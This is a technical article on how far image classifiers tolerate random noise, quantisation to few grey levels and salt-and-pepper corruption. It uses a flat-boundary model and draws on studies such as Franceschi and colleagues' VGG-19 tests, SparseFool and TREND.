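With κ = 0.1, the largest tenth carries about 60% of the energy. The table compares this with other noise. The last column shows how many pixel values change by less than half a grey level, a change that rounding to whole levels removes. Its first three entries are based on an assumed standard deviation of 46 grey levels.

| Noise | Energy in the largest tenth of changes | Values that barely change |
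|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 27% | 0.6% |
| Gaussian | 44% | 0.9% |
| ℓ1 ball | 60% | 1.5% |
| A tenth of pixels replaced | 100% | 90% |

ℓ1-ball noise is more uneven than ℓ∞ noise, but it still changes nearly every pixel value. Keeping 90% of its energy would require about a third of the entries. Gribonval and colleagues conclude that Laplace vectors are not compressible, meaning that no small set of entries approximates them well, and they call such vectors relatively flat.

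Random ℓ1 noise is easily mistaken for sparse noise because the smallest ℓ1 perturbation an attacker needs to fool a linear classifier changes a single pixel value. That perturbation lies at a corner of the ℓ1 ball. Noise drawn uniformly from the same ball almost never lands near a corner, because the corners contain a negligible part of the volume in high dimensions, so it changes the whole image.

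Training experiments also show that ℓ1-ball noise and pixel replacement have different effects. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images with added noise. They then tested the networks on nine families of noise, including the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls and a version of salt-and-pepper noise that sets a random fraction of the values to their minimum or maximum. Training on any of the ball noises helped against all the other ball noises but gave no effective protection against replaced values. Networks trained on replaced values improved mainly against that same kind of noise.

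For one network on CIFAR-100, the average error over all nine families was 54% after ordinary training. Training with the stronger of two settings for each noise reduced it to 34% for ℓ1, 35% for ℓ2 and 37% for ℓ∞, but only to 47% for replaced values. Eight of the nine families in that average are ball noises, which disadvantages training on replaced values. The results for each pair of noises are better evidence and show the same split. Siedel and colleagues also drew samples in 3,072 dimensions and found that replaced-value noise almost never falls in the region covered by an ℓ2 ball, while ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise largely share a region for most radii.

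The theory is still useful for salt-and-pepper noise where the boundary is nearly flat and the weights are spread out. In that case, the noise's variance along w matters more than the shape of its distribution, and one can calculate that variance for replaced pixels too. However, measuring a classifier's tolerance of ℓ1-ball noise does not measure its tolerance of sparse noise.

### Measured tolerances across norms

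Franceschi and colleagues first tested their results on their linear digit classifier, with ε = 1.5% and 1,000 test images for each value of p. They computed the exact worst-case distances with the formula |f(x)|/‖w‖_p'. The measured tolerances stayed between the theoretical limits for every p they tried, and they report that the estimate with the constant 0.72 was remarkably accurate.

Franceschi and colleagues fitted that constant to the experiment, so the digit results test how the tolerance changes with p but not its overall level. Even the test of the shape is not very strict, because their chart's vertical axis runs from 0.1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, and an error of 36% or 56% would shift a point by only about a twentieth of the height. The weights of a trained digit classifier may also be less even than random ones, which would raise the ratio for p near 1 and lower it for large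 p, bringing the measurements closer to the estimate at both ends.

Franceschi and colleagues ran a harder test on VGG-19, which has 1,000 classes and takes 192 times as many input values as a digit image contains. They used 200 ImageNet validation images, again with ε = 1.5%, and kept the constant from the digits. They estimated r_p* with DeepFool and took their theoretical limits from a version of Theorem 1 for boundaries that are nearly flat around the image. The estimate again followed the measured tolerances across all the values of p.

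Because of this cancellation, comparing norms tests how evenly the boundary normal is spread over the pixels. On a flat boundary, the tolerance depends on r_2* and the known conversion factor d^(1/p). The classifier affects how the ratio varies with p through r_p*, which depends on that spread. The estimate assumes a random normal, so its success on VGG-19 suggests that the normals near these images are not concentrated on a few pixel values. If they were, r_1* would be far smaller, and the estimate for p near 1 would be too low.

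The noise settings in the 2023 training study provide a rougher check on the conversion factor. Siedel and colleagues picked ten radii for each norm by hand, without using the formulas above. They aimed for a wide range and a comparable loss of accuracy in a standard network. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the table gives their largest radii as standard deviations in grey levels.

| Noise | Largest radius, CIFAR | Standard deviation | Largest radius, Tiny ImageNet | Standard deviation |
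|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | 200 | 23 | 1,500 | 44 |
| ℓ2 ball | 5 | 23 | 20 | 46 |
| ℓ∞ ball | 0.15 | 22 | 0.3 | 44 |

The radii differ by factors of more than 1,000, but within each dataset the standard deviations are nearly equal. So noises that the researchers judged to do similar damage had almost the same strength per pixel value. For the smallest radii, though, the standard deviations differ by up to a factor of two. Hand-picked settings are weaker evidence than a measured tolerance, but these come from different networks and images and were not chosen to fit the theory.

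### Gaussian noise that varies between pixels

If only the variance along w matters, then noise with unequal or correlated pixel values should follow the same rule, with the variance adjusted. Theorem 2 of Franceschi and colleagues makes this precise for Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled as in the previous section:

ζ₁'(ε) · ‖w‖_2 / ‖√Σ w‖_2 ≤ r_Σ,ε / r_2* ≤ ζ₂'(ε) · ‖w‖_2 / ‖√Σ w‖_2

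Here r_Σ,ε is the factor by which one must scale the noise to change the label with probability ε. The ratio ‖w‖_2 / ‖√Σ w‖_2 is the one that took the place of √d for uneven noise. Unlike the constants in Theorem 1, the ones here are explicit for any ε below 1/3:

ζ₁'(ε) = 1/√(2 ln(1/ε)) and ζ₂'(ε) = 1/√(1 − √(3ε))

At ε = 15% they are 0.51 and 1.74. The exact value for a single flat boundary, 1/z = 0.96, lies between them.

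The paper also shows that if w is a random direction, the ratio is usually close to √d, as long as the noise is not confined to a few directions. For noise of equal strength in m pixel values, the ratio typically varies by about 1/√(2m) of its value from one random w to another, which is 7% for 100 noisy values and less than 2% for 2,000. Concentrating the noise in one part of the image should therefore make little difference, provided that the classifier is not especially sensitive to that part.

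The white-pixel experiment from the previous section tested this prediction on VGG-19. Franceschi and colleagues set a brightness threshold and gave each pixel above it noise with a variance proportional to its brightness. This noise resembles shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light at a camera's sensor. They scaled the noise so that every image received the same total amount. In an image with little white the noise fell on a few pixels, and in a very white image it spread over most of them.

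The predicted range of √d/2 to 2√d comes from rounding the constants in Theorem 2 outwards. For an image with d = 150,528 values, the range is 194 to 776, regardless of how much white the image contains. The very white images that exceeded the upper limit therefore tolerated more noise than the theory allows.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random variation should be smallest when the noise covers many pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the cause is a link between white pixels and backgrounds. On a flat boundary, typical weights give a ratio of 374, so for this link to explain a ratio of 776, the average squared weight in w would have to be less than a quarter as large for the white pixels as for the whole image. This would make sense if blank backgrounds have little effect on VGG-19's output. But the experiment did not measure the weights directly, and a curved boundary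 could also raise the tolerance.

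## Why can an image be reduced to a few grey levels without changing its label?

Rounding an image to a few grey levels changes almost every pixel value, but most of these errors cancel out in a classifier's score. If the errors behave like random noise, an ImageNet network should tolerate rounding to about eight levels, even when a deliberately chosen change of a tenth of a grey level per value can alter its label. Franceschi and colleagues found roughly this tolerance in VGG-19, although they did not round the images in the way the theory assumes.

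### When rounding error behaves like noise

In the uniform-noise model of rounding error, each pixel value's error is an independent random draw from the range −Δ/2 to Δ/2, so its standard deviation is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ.

William Bennett analysed the errors of rounded signals in 1948, and Bernard Widrow later found conditions under which this model is exact. The main requirement is that the signal varies enough compared with the step Δ. Suppose a pixel value, given the values around it, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By Widrow's method, the probability density of the error differs from a flat one by less than 2% if σ is half of Δ, but by almost 60% if σ is a quarter of Δ.

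Gravel whose pixels vary with a standard deviation of 16 grey levels meets the half-step condition for Δ = 32. In a clear sky where the only unpredictable variation is camera noise of 2 grey levels, the condition holds only up to Δ = 4. Rounding to eight levels uses a step of about 32, so the model should work in the textured parts of a photograph but fail in the smooth parts.

### Errors that follow the picture

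Quantisation distorts smooth gradients. Suppose a grey sky, 224 by 224 pixels, brightens steadily from 96 on the left to 160 on the right, and we round each value to the nearest multiple of 32. The table shows the left half of one row. The right half repeats the pattern.

| Column | Brightness | Rounded value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 28 | 104 | 96 | −8 |
| 55 | 111.7 | 96 | −15.7 |
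| 57 | 112.3 | 128 | +15.7 |
| 84 | 120 | 128 | +8 |
| 112 | 128 | 128 | 0 |

The errors are spread evenly from −16 to 16, so a histogram of them would look like the uniform model. But their arrangement in the image isn't random, since none of the 12,544 pixels in the leftmost quarter of the sky has a positive error.

The effect depends on the classifier. If a linear classifier adds up the brightness of that quarter, plain rounding lowers its score by almost 100,000, whereas independent errors of the same size would typically change it by about 1,000. If its weights instead alternate between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, plain rounding leaves the score unchanged, while independent errors would still change it by about 1,000. The uniform model can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the effect of rounding.

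Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, argue that plain rounding error is more like an adversarial perturbation than random noise is, because neighbouring errors resemble each other. When they round images for training, they first add random noise of up to Δ/4 in either direction. Values close to a level still go to that level, but values near the midpoint between two levels may go to either, which makes neighbouring errors somewhat less alike.

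Noise of up to Δ/2 in either direction removes the bias completely. A pixel at 104 then goes to 128 a quarter of the time and to 96 the rest of the time, so its average is still 104. Over a large area of sky the errors nearly cancel. But the noise makes the errors in single pixels larger. Averaged over all shades, their variance is Δ²/6, twice that of the uniform model.

According to dithering theory, the uniform model becomes exact if one adds this noise before rounding and subtracts the same noise afterwards. The remaining error is then uniform and independent of the picture, however coarse the step. The resulting values no longer lie on a few levels, so this method doesn't save space, but it is useful for experiments.

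### From the nearest boundary to the number of levels

Since the uniform model amounts to noise from an ℓ∞ ball of radius Δ/2, the largest tolerable step is twice the random-noise tolerance r_∞,ε. For p = ∞, the gamma function in the practical estimate from the previous section equals 1, and the estimate becomes

r_∞,ε ≈ (ζ₀/√π) · √d · r_∞*

where ζ₀ is 0.72 at ε = 1.5%. Doubling this tolerance gives the step, and dividing the brightness range by the step gives the number of levels:

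Δ = (2ζ₀/√π) · √d · r_∞*

number of levels = 255/Δ

number of bits = log₂(255/Δ)

For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388 and 2ζ₀/√π is about 0.81, so Δ is about 315 times r_∞*. If the smallest chosen perturbation changes each value by 0.1 grey level, the tolerable step is 31.5 grey levels. That leaves about 8 levels (255/31.5), which take 3 bits.

| r_∞*, in grey levels | Tolerable step Δ | Levels | Bits |
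|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 7.9 | 32 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 15.8 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 31.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 4 | 2 |

Each doubling of the worst-case distance saves one bit. All the distances in the table are smaller than one grey level, so saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the chosen change. (Strictly, 255/Δ counts the steps between levels. A scale with levels at both 0 and 255 has one level more than it has steps, which matters only when there are very few.)

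The formula is somewhat cautious for a single flat boundary. As the previous section showed, the constant 0.72 is 36% too low for ℓ∞ noise if the boundary normal is a random direction. In the worked example, r_2* would be about 31 grey levels, and setting the standard deviation of the rounding error to r_2*/z gives

Δ = √12 · r_2* / z ≈ 49 grey levels

The formula gives about five levels, or 2.4 bits. The image could need almost one more bit if all 999 other class boundaries were as close as the nearest one. Fully random dithering would add another half a bit, because it doubles the variance of the error. So the formula should be accurate to within a bit or so, as long as the errors don't tend to point towards the boundary.

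### The test on VGG-19

Franceschi and colleagues tested the formula on 8,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. For each one, they searched exhaustively for the smallest number of bits at which VGG-19 gave the same label as it did for the original. They plotted this number against the logarithm of r_∞*, which they estimated for each image. They report that the formula approximated the measured values well and that most images kept their label under heavy quantisation, for example at 3 bits. One of their sample pictures is visibly distorted at that depth but still gets the correct label.

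This is decent evidence, since the constant came from a linear digit classifier and was not refitted. But the formula gives the step size at which 1.5% of random error patterns would change the label, whereas the search tests the single pattern that real rounding produces for each image and bit depth. With a single flat boundary, halving the number of levels would raise the chance of a change from 1.5% to about 14%, and halving it again would raise it to about 29%. Most images should then keep their label well below the predicted number of bits. If the measured values lie close to the formula, the images lost their labels at a higher bit depth than this simple model implies. Several nearby classes could explain that, as could a rounding method that does more damage at a given bit depth than uniform rounding.

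Franceschi and colleagues used minimum-variance quantisation, which fits the permitted colours to each image, and added dithering to make the result look better. The derivation instead assumes equal steps in every colour channel and no dithering.

### Eight levels or eight colours?

It also matters whether bits are counted per channel or per pixel. Three bits per channel give eight levels each of red, green and blue, or 512 possible colours, while three bits per pixel give only eight colours. The derivation counts bits per channel, but the paper does not specify which count the experiment uses.

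The wording suggests that the test used a palette. MathWorks' documentation for the MATLAB function *rgb2ind* uses the term "minimum variance quantization" for a method that cuts the cube of all RGB colours into boxes of different sizes, depending on how the image's colours are distributed. The user sets the maximum number of colours, and the function dithers by default. This closely matches the description of the VGG-19 test but doesn't prove that it used a palette, because Franceschi and colleagues don't name their software, and one could also apply a minimum-variance method to each channel separately.

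If the test used palettes, VGG-19 may have tolerated much more distortion than the formula predicts. For an image whose colours fill the RGB cube, eight colours amount to two levels per channel. The step is then about 128 grey levels and the standard deviation of the error is about 37, compared with 9 for eight levels per channel. Most photographs fill less of the cube, because their red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. In a purely grey image, eight colours are eight grey levels, so the two meanings are the same.

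According to the formula, doubling r_∞* saves one bit. With a palette that has to cover the whole colour cube, doubling the step would save three bits, because each of the three channels needs half as many levels. The good fit across images that Franceschi and colleagues report is therefore consistent with counting levels per channel, or with using palettes for images whose colours lie nearly along a line. They seem more likely to have used a palette, so the test is better evidence that the tolerance is large than that the constant in the formula is right.

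### Fixed networks and fewer colours

Later studies offer several ways to check whether this tolerance is general, but they differ in the images used for training. Those closest to the VGG-19 test train a network on ordinary images and then reduce the colours of the test images.

Some robustness benchmarks include colour quantisation. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) lowers the bit depth of RGB images at five strengths, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists this corruption among the distortions in the ImageNet version of that benchmark. The usual summary scores are little help in finding the bit depth at which a network's labels change. Mean corruption error divides a network's error rate on each corruption by that of a baseline network, then averages over all the corruptions, from fog to motion blur. Two networks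 with the same score could therefore start to mislabel images at quite different bit depths.

*Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond* (Hou, Zheng and Gould, 2022) concentrates on colour palettes and includes a photograph of a dog that a network recognises in full colour. When MedianCut, a standard method that groups similar colours, reduces the photograph to 16 colours, it still looks much like the original to a person, but the network no longer recognises it. The network also fails at four and two colours. One photograph can't show how common such failures are, but it is a reason not to assume that 3 bits is safe for every image.

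Hou and colleagues then built ColorCNN, a network that decides which pixels should share a colour, and trained it to make the reduced images easy for an existing classifier to recognise. Even with only two or four colours, its images keep features such as a cat's stripes or the outline, windscreen and wheels of a car, and the classifier recognises them much more accurately than images reduced by standard methods. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Dataset Color Quantization* that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that ColorCNN had reduced to four colours.

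A classifier can therefore do much better on one picture than on another with the same number of colours. In geometric terms, ColorCNN selects rounding errors that move the image away from the decision boundary, or at least not towards it. These errors are the opposite of an adversarial perturbation, so the classifier's success on them doesn't measure how well it tolerates errors that weren't selected this way.

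### Networks trained on rounded images

A network can also learn from rounded images. Its accuracy then depends on how much information about the labels remains after rounding, and its decision boundary may be quite different from that of a network trained on ordinary images.

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network for each bit depth (bits per channel) and tested it on images rounded in the same way. They rounded by dividing the range into equal bins and moving each value to the middle of its bin. They also tried halftoning, which imitates shades with patterns of dots, as newspapers do. The table shows the accuracy of their ResNet-18 networks.

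| Input | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.3% | 72.6% | 55.7% |
| 256 levels per channel | 94.0% | 72.4% | 55.6% |
| 64 levels | 93.9% | 72.6% | 55.4% |
| 16 levels | 93.4% | 71.1% | 55.1% |
| 4 levels | 88.2% | 62.7% | 50.1% |
| 2 levels | 78.3% | 48.2% | 40.3% |
| Halftone | 87.0% | 59.0% | 47.0% |

Reducing images to sixteen levels barely lowers accuracy. Reducing them to four lowers it by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and by 10 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The accuracy of VGG-11, an older and simpler design, falls similarly on CIFAR-10, from 88.6% at full precision to 82.6% with four levels and 74.1% with two. The ImageNet figures warrant some caution, because this ResNet-18's accuracy is well below the 69.8% that Ravikumar and colleagues list for the same design elsewhere in the paper.

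Halftoning normally uses only two levels, yet the halftone networks scored 7 to 11 points higher than the plain two-level networks. This is probably because halftoning, like dithering, preserves average brightness in the density of its dots, and the network can recover that brightness by averaging neighbouring pixels.

To shrink training sets, Yu and colleagues also trained networks on reduced images, but tested the networks on full-colour originals. They sorted the images into 20 groups with similar colours and gave each group a shared palette. The palette favoured colours from the regions that mattered most to an existing classifier, and a final adjustment preserved edges. Here "bits" clearly refers to the size of the palette, so 2 bits means four colours per image.

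| Colours per training image | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, ImageNet | Swin, CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full colour | 95.45% | 73.54% | – | – |
| 32 | 94.39% | 66.99% | 87.66% | 68.38% |
| 16 | 93.34% | 64.34% | 84.91% | 65.19% |
| 8 | 91.02% | 62.02% | 80.82% | 63.72% |
| 4 | 89.15% | 49.69% | 76.83% | 47.19% |
| 2 | 79.90% | 35.95% | 70.54% | 35.42% |

Swin and ViT-Small are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Reducing CIFAR-10 images from 32 colours to four lowers Swin's accuracy by almost 11 points and ResNet-18's by about 5. Transformers may depend more on fine shades, or they may learn less efficiently from small datasets, and we can't tell which without a full-colour baseline for either transformer. These figures don't directly show whether a transformer trained on ordinary photographs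 would keep its labels when the photographs lose their shades.

ColorCNN's results show that mixing the two kinds of test is misleading. An ordinary network recognised its four-colour images with 77% accuracy, but Yu and colleagues report only about 58% for a network trained on those images and tested on the originals. MedianCut, which tries to match the colours without using the classifier, gave 78% in the same training test. Yu and colleagues attribute ColorCNN's lower result to distorted textures in its images. Alternatively, some of what ColorCNN preserves may be useful mainly to the classifier that guided it.

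*Metasurface-generated large and arbitrary analog convolution kernels for accelerated machine vision* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that performs the first layer of a network with light. It classified 96.58% of handwritten digits correctly from 2-bit images. This result is weak evidence about photographs, because handwritten digits are nearly black and white to begin with and rounding removes little from them.

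### Flat boundaries, coarse shape or training?

There are at least three explanations for why an ordinary network gives an image the same label after it loses most of its shades. The geometric explanation is that the boundary is nearly flat and the rounding errors don't especially tend to point towards it. The VGG-19 test supports this, because the formula predicted how many bits each image needed from its worst-case distance. But a similar trend would appear under almost any explanation, since images that the network classifies by a wide margin should survive more damage of every kind. Only the exact rate, one bit for each doubling of r_∞*, is specific to the geometric explanation, and the uncertainty about palettes makes that rate hard to check.

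Rounding may be harmless because it preserves the features the network relies on. Addepalli and colleagues show a photograph in which the three most significant bits of each value make the picture recognisable and the other five add only fine detail. Three bits give eight levels, the number that VGG-19 seemed to need. The features that ColorCNN preserves are consistent with this explanation. So is a test by Yu and colleagues, in which adjusting the palettes to preserve edges raised accuracy by about 2 points with four colours and 3 with two. However, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, which coarse rounding damages more than it does outlines.

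This explanation is compatible with a flat boundary. A linear classifier can also ignore fine detail if its weights vary slowly across the image. It would tolerate dithering well, because the errors cancel within each small area, but it would be more sensitive to the broad bands of error that plain rounding leaves in a sky. A test that uses only dithered images, like the one on VGG-19, could miss that weakness.

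Training may also contribute. ImageNet's pictures come from the web, and a network would learn to label rounded images correctly from any that had already lost most of their colours. Experiments by Ravikumar and colleagues show that networks can learn this, but it is unknown whether VGG-19's training set contained enough such pictures to matter. Training on them might also move the boundary. Addepalli and colleagues trained networks to give similar scores to an image and its rounded version, and argue mathematically that this makes the scores change more slowly around each image. Such a network could tolerate coarser rounding simply because its boundaries are farther from the images. The geometric formula would then still hold, with a larger r_∞*.

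To separate the explanations, one could give a network four errors of the same typical size for every image and step:

- the error from plain rounding
- the same error with its sign reversed
- the same error values, shuffled among the pixels
- the uniform error that remains after adding noise, rounding and subtracting the noise again

If the boundary is flat and its normal has no particular pattern, plain, reversed, shuffled and uniform errors should all change about the same share of labels. If the boundary is flat but the weights vary slowly across the image, plain and reversed errors should change equal shares, and both should change more than shuffled or uniform errors. The reversed error is the most informative because it is exactly as large as the rounding error and has the same bands, but it makes the brightness drop where rounding makes it jump up, so it disrupts the coarse picture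 instead of simplifying it. If plain rounding changed far fewer labels than its reverse, the network's tolerance would depend on keeping the picture's structure, and the half-space model would not be enough to explain it.

Testing the role of training requires a second network, trained in the same way but without pictures that have few distinct colours. If it tolerated plain rounding less well than the original network but tolerated the other three errors equally well, the pictures with few colours would be responsible for the original's greater tolerance of rounding. If its tolerance of all four errors fell in step with r_2*, those pictures would only have moved the boundary farther from the images.

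## How many randomly corrupted pixels can a classifier tolerate?

If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an image 0.2 from a flat decision boundary should usually keep its label when salt-and-pepper noise replaces about 3% of its values. The tolerance of real networks varies widely around this estimate. In tests on four ImageNet networks, corrupting about 0.2% of each image at random changed 10% to 18% of labels. Yet a vision transformer still classified most small photographs correctly when the noise corrupted 10% of their pixels. A network's design and training images both affect its tolerance.

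### Calculating the tolerated fraction

When the boundary is flat, the effect of salt-and-pepper noise, like that of ball noise, depends mainly on its overall strength. Suppose the noise replaces each value independently with probability q, setting it to 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let s be the mean squared change in a replaced value. About q·d of the image's d values change, so the squared length of the noise is about q·d·s.

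If the noise has no special tendency to point along the boundary normal, its typical component in that direction is √(q·s). Setting this equal to r_2*/z, as for other random noise, gives the tolerated fraction:

q ≈ r_2*² / (s · z²)

The value of s depends on the picture. Setting a value x to black changes it by x, and setting it to white changes it by 1 − x, so the mean squared change is ¼ + (x − ½)². This is 0.25 for a mid-grey value and 0.5 for a black or white one. A photograph whose values typically differ from mid-grey by 57 grey levels has s = 0.3.

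If r_2* = 0.2, s = 0.3 and ε = 1.5%, then z = 2.17 and the tolerated fraction is 0.04/(0.3 × 4.71), or about 2.8%. These values are illustrative, not measured. The table repeats the calculation for other distances. The last column gives the rounding step whose errors would be equally strong under the uniform-noise model.

| r_2* (0–1 scale) | Tolerated fraction q | Values replaced in an ImageNet photograph | Equivalent rounding step, in grey levels |
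|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18% | 270 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1,070 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 4,260 | 81 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 17,000 | 163 |

Doubling the distance to the decision boundary doubles the tolerable rounding step Δ but quadruples the tolerable fraction q of corrupted values, because the variance of rounding noise is proportional to Δ², while that of sparse noise is proportional to q.

The tolerated fraction does not depend on the input dimension, so a CIFAR-10 photograph at a distance of 0.2 also tolerates 2.8% corruption, although that is only 87 of its 3,072 values. Raising ε from 1.5% to 15% increases the same image's tolerance from 2.8% to 12%. If all 999 rival classes of an ImageNet network were as close as the nearest one, the tolerance at ε = 1.5% could fall to about 0.8%.

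### Contrast, colour and small numbers

Salt-and-pepper noise also lowers the contrast of the picture. On average, it turns a value x into (1 − q)·x + q/2, which moves the whole image a fraction q of the way towards mid-grey. For a linear classifier with score f, the average score after the noise is

(1 − q) · f(image) + q · f(grey)

where "grey" is a uniform mid-grey picture. If that picture lies exactly on the boundary, 2.8% corruption lowers the average score by just 2.8%. But if it lies far beyond the boundary, the loss of contrast can change the label by itself. At 10% corruption, this happens when the grey picture's score has the opposite sign and is nine times as large as the image's.

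Unlike the random errors, this drift towards grey doesn't cancel out over many pixels. Symmetrical noise can cross a single flat boundary at most half the time, but noise that drifts towards the boundary can cross it almost every time.

In colour images, "10% corruption" is ambiguous. Some noise models replace each red, green and blue value independently, so at q = 10% about 27% of the pixels have at least one wrong value. Others turn whole pixels black or white, which makes the errors in the three channels correlated. If the classifier gives the three channels equal weights, these errors add up instead of partly cancelling. The variance along the boundary normal is then up to three times as large, and the tolerated fraction in the example drops from 2.8% to about 0.9%. If the three weights add up to zero, as they do for a classifier that responds only to differences between colours, turning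 a grey pixel black or white does not change the score.

The formula also holds only if enough values are corrupted for their combined effect to follow a normal distribution. In a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, 2.8% is only 22 values, and even fewer may fall where the classifier has large weights.

The formula can be far off for a classifier that depends on a single pixel value. The label changes only if the noise hits that value and moves it in the right direction, which happens with probability q/2. At ε = 1.5%, the classifier therefore tolerates 3% corruption for any r_2* small enough that a single replacement can cross the boundary. For r_2* = 0.02, the formula gives 0.03%, which is a hundred times too low. If the boundary is further away than the value can move, no amount of salt-and-pepper noise changes the label.

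### Accuracy at 10% corruption

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% salt-and-pepper noise. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The table also includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and Poisson noise (also called shot noise) from the same test.

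| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Poisson noise | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| 10% salt-and-pepper noise | 10.0% | 62.0% |

Athreya and Rosen consider the transformer's fall to 62.0% disproportionate for noise that affects only a tenth of the pixels. But with s = 0.3, the salt-and-pepper noise has a variance of 0.03 per value, three times that of the Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise with the same variance as the Gaussian noise would replace only about 3.3% of the values. The results therefore don't show that isolated black and white pixels are worse than Gaussian noise of equal variance.

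ResNet-50's collapse is harder to explain with the half-space model. With symmetrical noise and a single flat boundary, at least half of the correct labels would stay the same, so accuracy would be about 45% or more. ResNet-50 scored exactly 10.0% under both salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise. A network that gave every image the same label would get the same score, because the test set had 20 images from each of ten classes. This suggests but doesn't prove that the noise pushed nearly all the images into one region instead of scattering them across nearby boundaries.

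The comparison between the networks has other limits. With only 200 test images, the transformer's 62.0% is uncertain by about 7 points either way. The two networks also learned from different images. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs, and Athreya and Rosen then fine-tuned it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15,000 for ResNet-50. The transformer also has more than three times as many weights, so its advantage could come from its size, its earlier training or its architecture.

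Image size can also affect such results, so a corruption percentage means little without the image size at which the noise was added. This transformer takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 photograph has to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. If noise is added before the enlargement, each corrupted pixel becomes a large blotch. Noise added afterwards corrupts separate pixels within each enlarged one, and the network can average over them. For a linear classifier that uses only those averages, the tolerated fraction is up to 49 times as high when the noise is added after the enlargement.

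An older benchmark, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies impulse noise to ImageNet photographs at five strengths, replacing between 3% and 27% of the pixel values. A standard ResNet-50 of that period classified about three-quarters of the clean photographs correctly, but just under a quarter of the noisy ones on average across the five strengths. A single flat boundary can't explain this loss either, although ImageNet's 999 rival classes may explain part of it.

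Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they have no fixed list of labels from which to calculate r_p,ε. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) studies how noise affects one such model, LLaVA-1.5, which turns an image into 576 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that describes a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. To save computing time, some methods keep only the tokens that seem most important. Mild Gaussian noise pushed 13 of one method's 15 highest-ranked tokens out of the top 15, but the model's overall accuracy hardly changed because neighbouring patches carry nearly the same information. With much stronger noise, or fewer tokens, performance fell sharply.

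Rossigneux and colleagues designed a selection method that groups similar tokens, keeps one from each group and reduces the noise in it. They report consistent gains over other selection methods on MM-VET, a test of visual question answering, under a wide range of Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. This comparison doesn't measure how many corrupted pixels the full model can tolerate, but it does suggest that redundancy between neighbouring patches is one source of tolerance.

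### Random pixels against chosen ones

An attacker who chooses which pixels to change needs far fewer of them. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, developed a search method that makes use of the half-space model. SparseFool works in four steps:

1. Use DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. Estimate the boundary normal there and treat the boundary as flat.
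3. Change the pixel value with the largest weight until the image reaches the flat boundary or the value reaches its limit. If it reaches its limit first, move on to the value with the next largest weight.
4. If the network's label still hasn't changed, repeat from the new image.

The limits on pixel values are essential. When Modas and colleagues ignored them, a simpler method changed the label that VGG-16, an ImageNet network, gave to almost every image by altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels. But many of the new values were darker than black or brighter than white. After the team clipped the values to the permitted range, only 13% of the images still had a new label.

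SparseFool stays within the limits, and it changed the label of every image in a test on 4,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, Modas and colleagues set randomly chosen values to 0 or 255, replacing as many in each colour channel as SparseFool typically changed there.

| Network | Median share of pixels SparseFool changed | Labels changed by SparseFool | Labels changed by random replacement |
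|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.18% | 100% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23% | 100% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.29% | 100% | 14.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.14% | 100% | 9.6% |

The random column is more surprising than the gap between the columns. If every image were 0.2 from a flat boundary, replacing 0.2% of the values at random would almost never change a label, because the boundary would be eight standard deviations away. The half-space model could produce VGG-16's 18.2% only if at least a third of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary.

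That may be the case. VGG-16 classifies only 72% of its test images correctly, and many of the others probably lie close to a boundary. But isolated black and white dots may also move images towards the boundary more efficiently than noise in a random direction, because the first layers of convolutional networks respond to sharp local changes like these dots. Measuring r_2* for the same images would show which explanation is right.

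The half-space model also gives a rough estimate of how many values an attacker would need to change if they could choose which ones. For an ImageNet photograph with r_2* = 0.2 and randomly distributed weights, changing the 20 to 40 or so values with the largest weights would take the image to the boundary, with the exact number depending on how far each value can move. Random noise needs to replace about 4,260 values to change the label 1.5% of the time.

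Later attacks found even sparser perturbations than SparseFool. The method in *σ-zero* (2024) needed to change a median of five values, or 0.003% of the input, on ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. This median covers all the test images, so if it counts images the network already misclassified as needing no changes, the median for correctly classified images would be higher.

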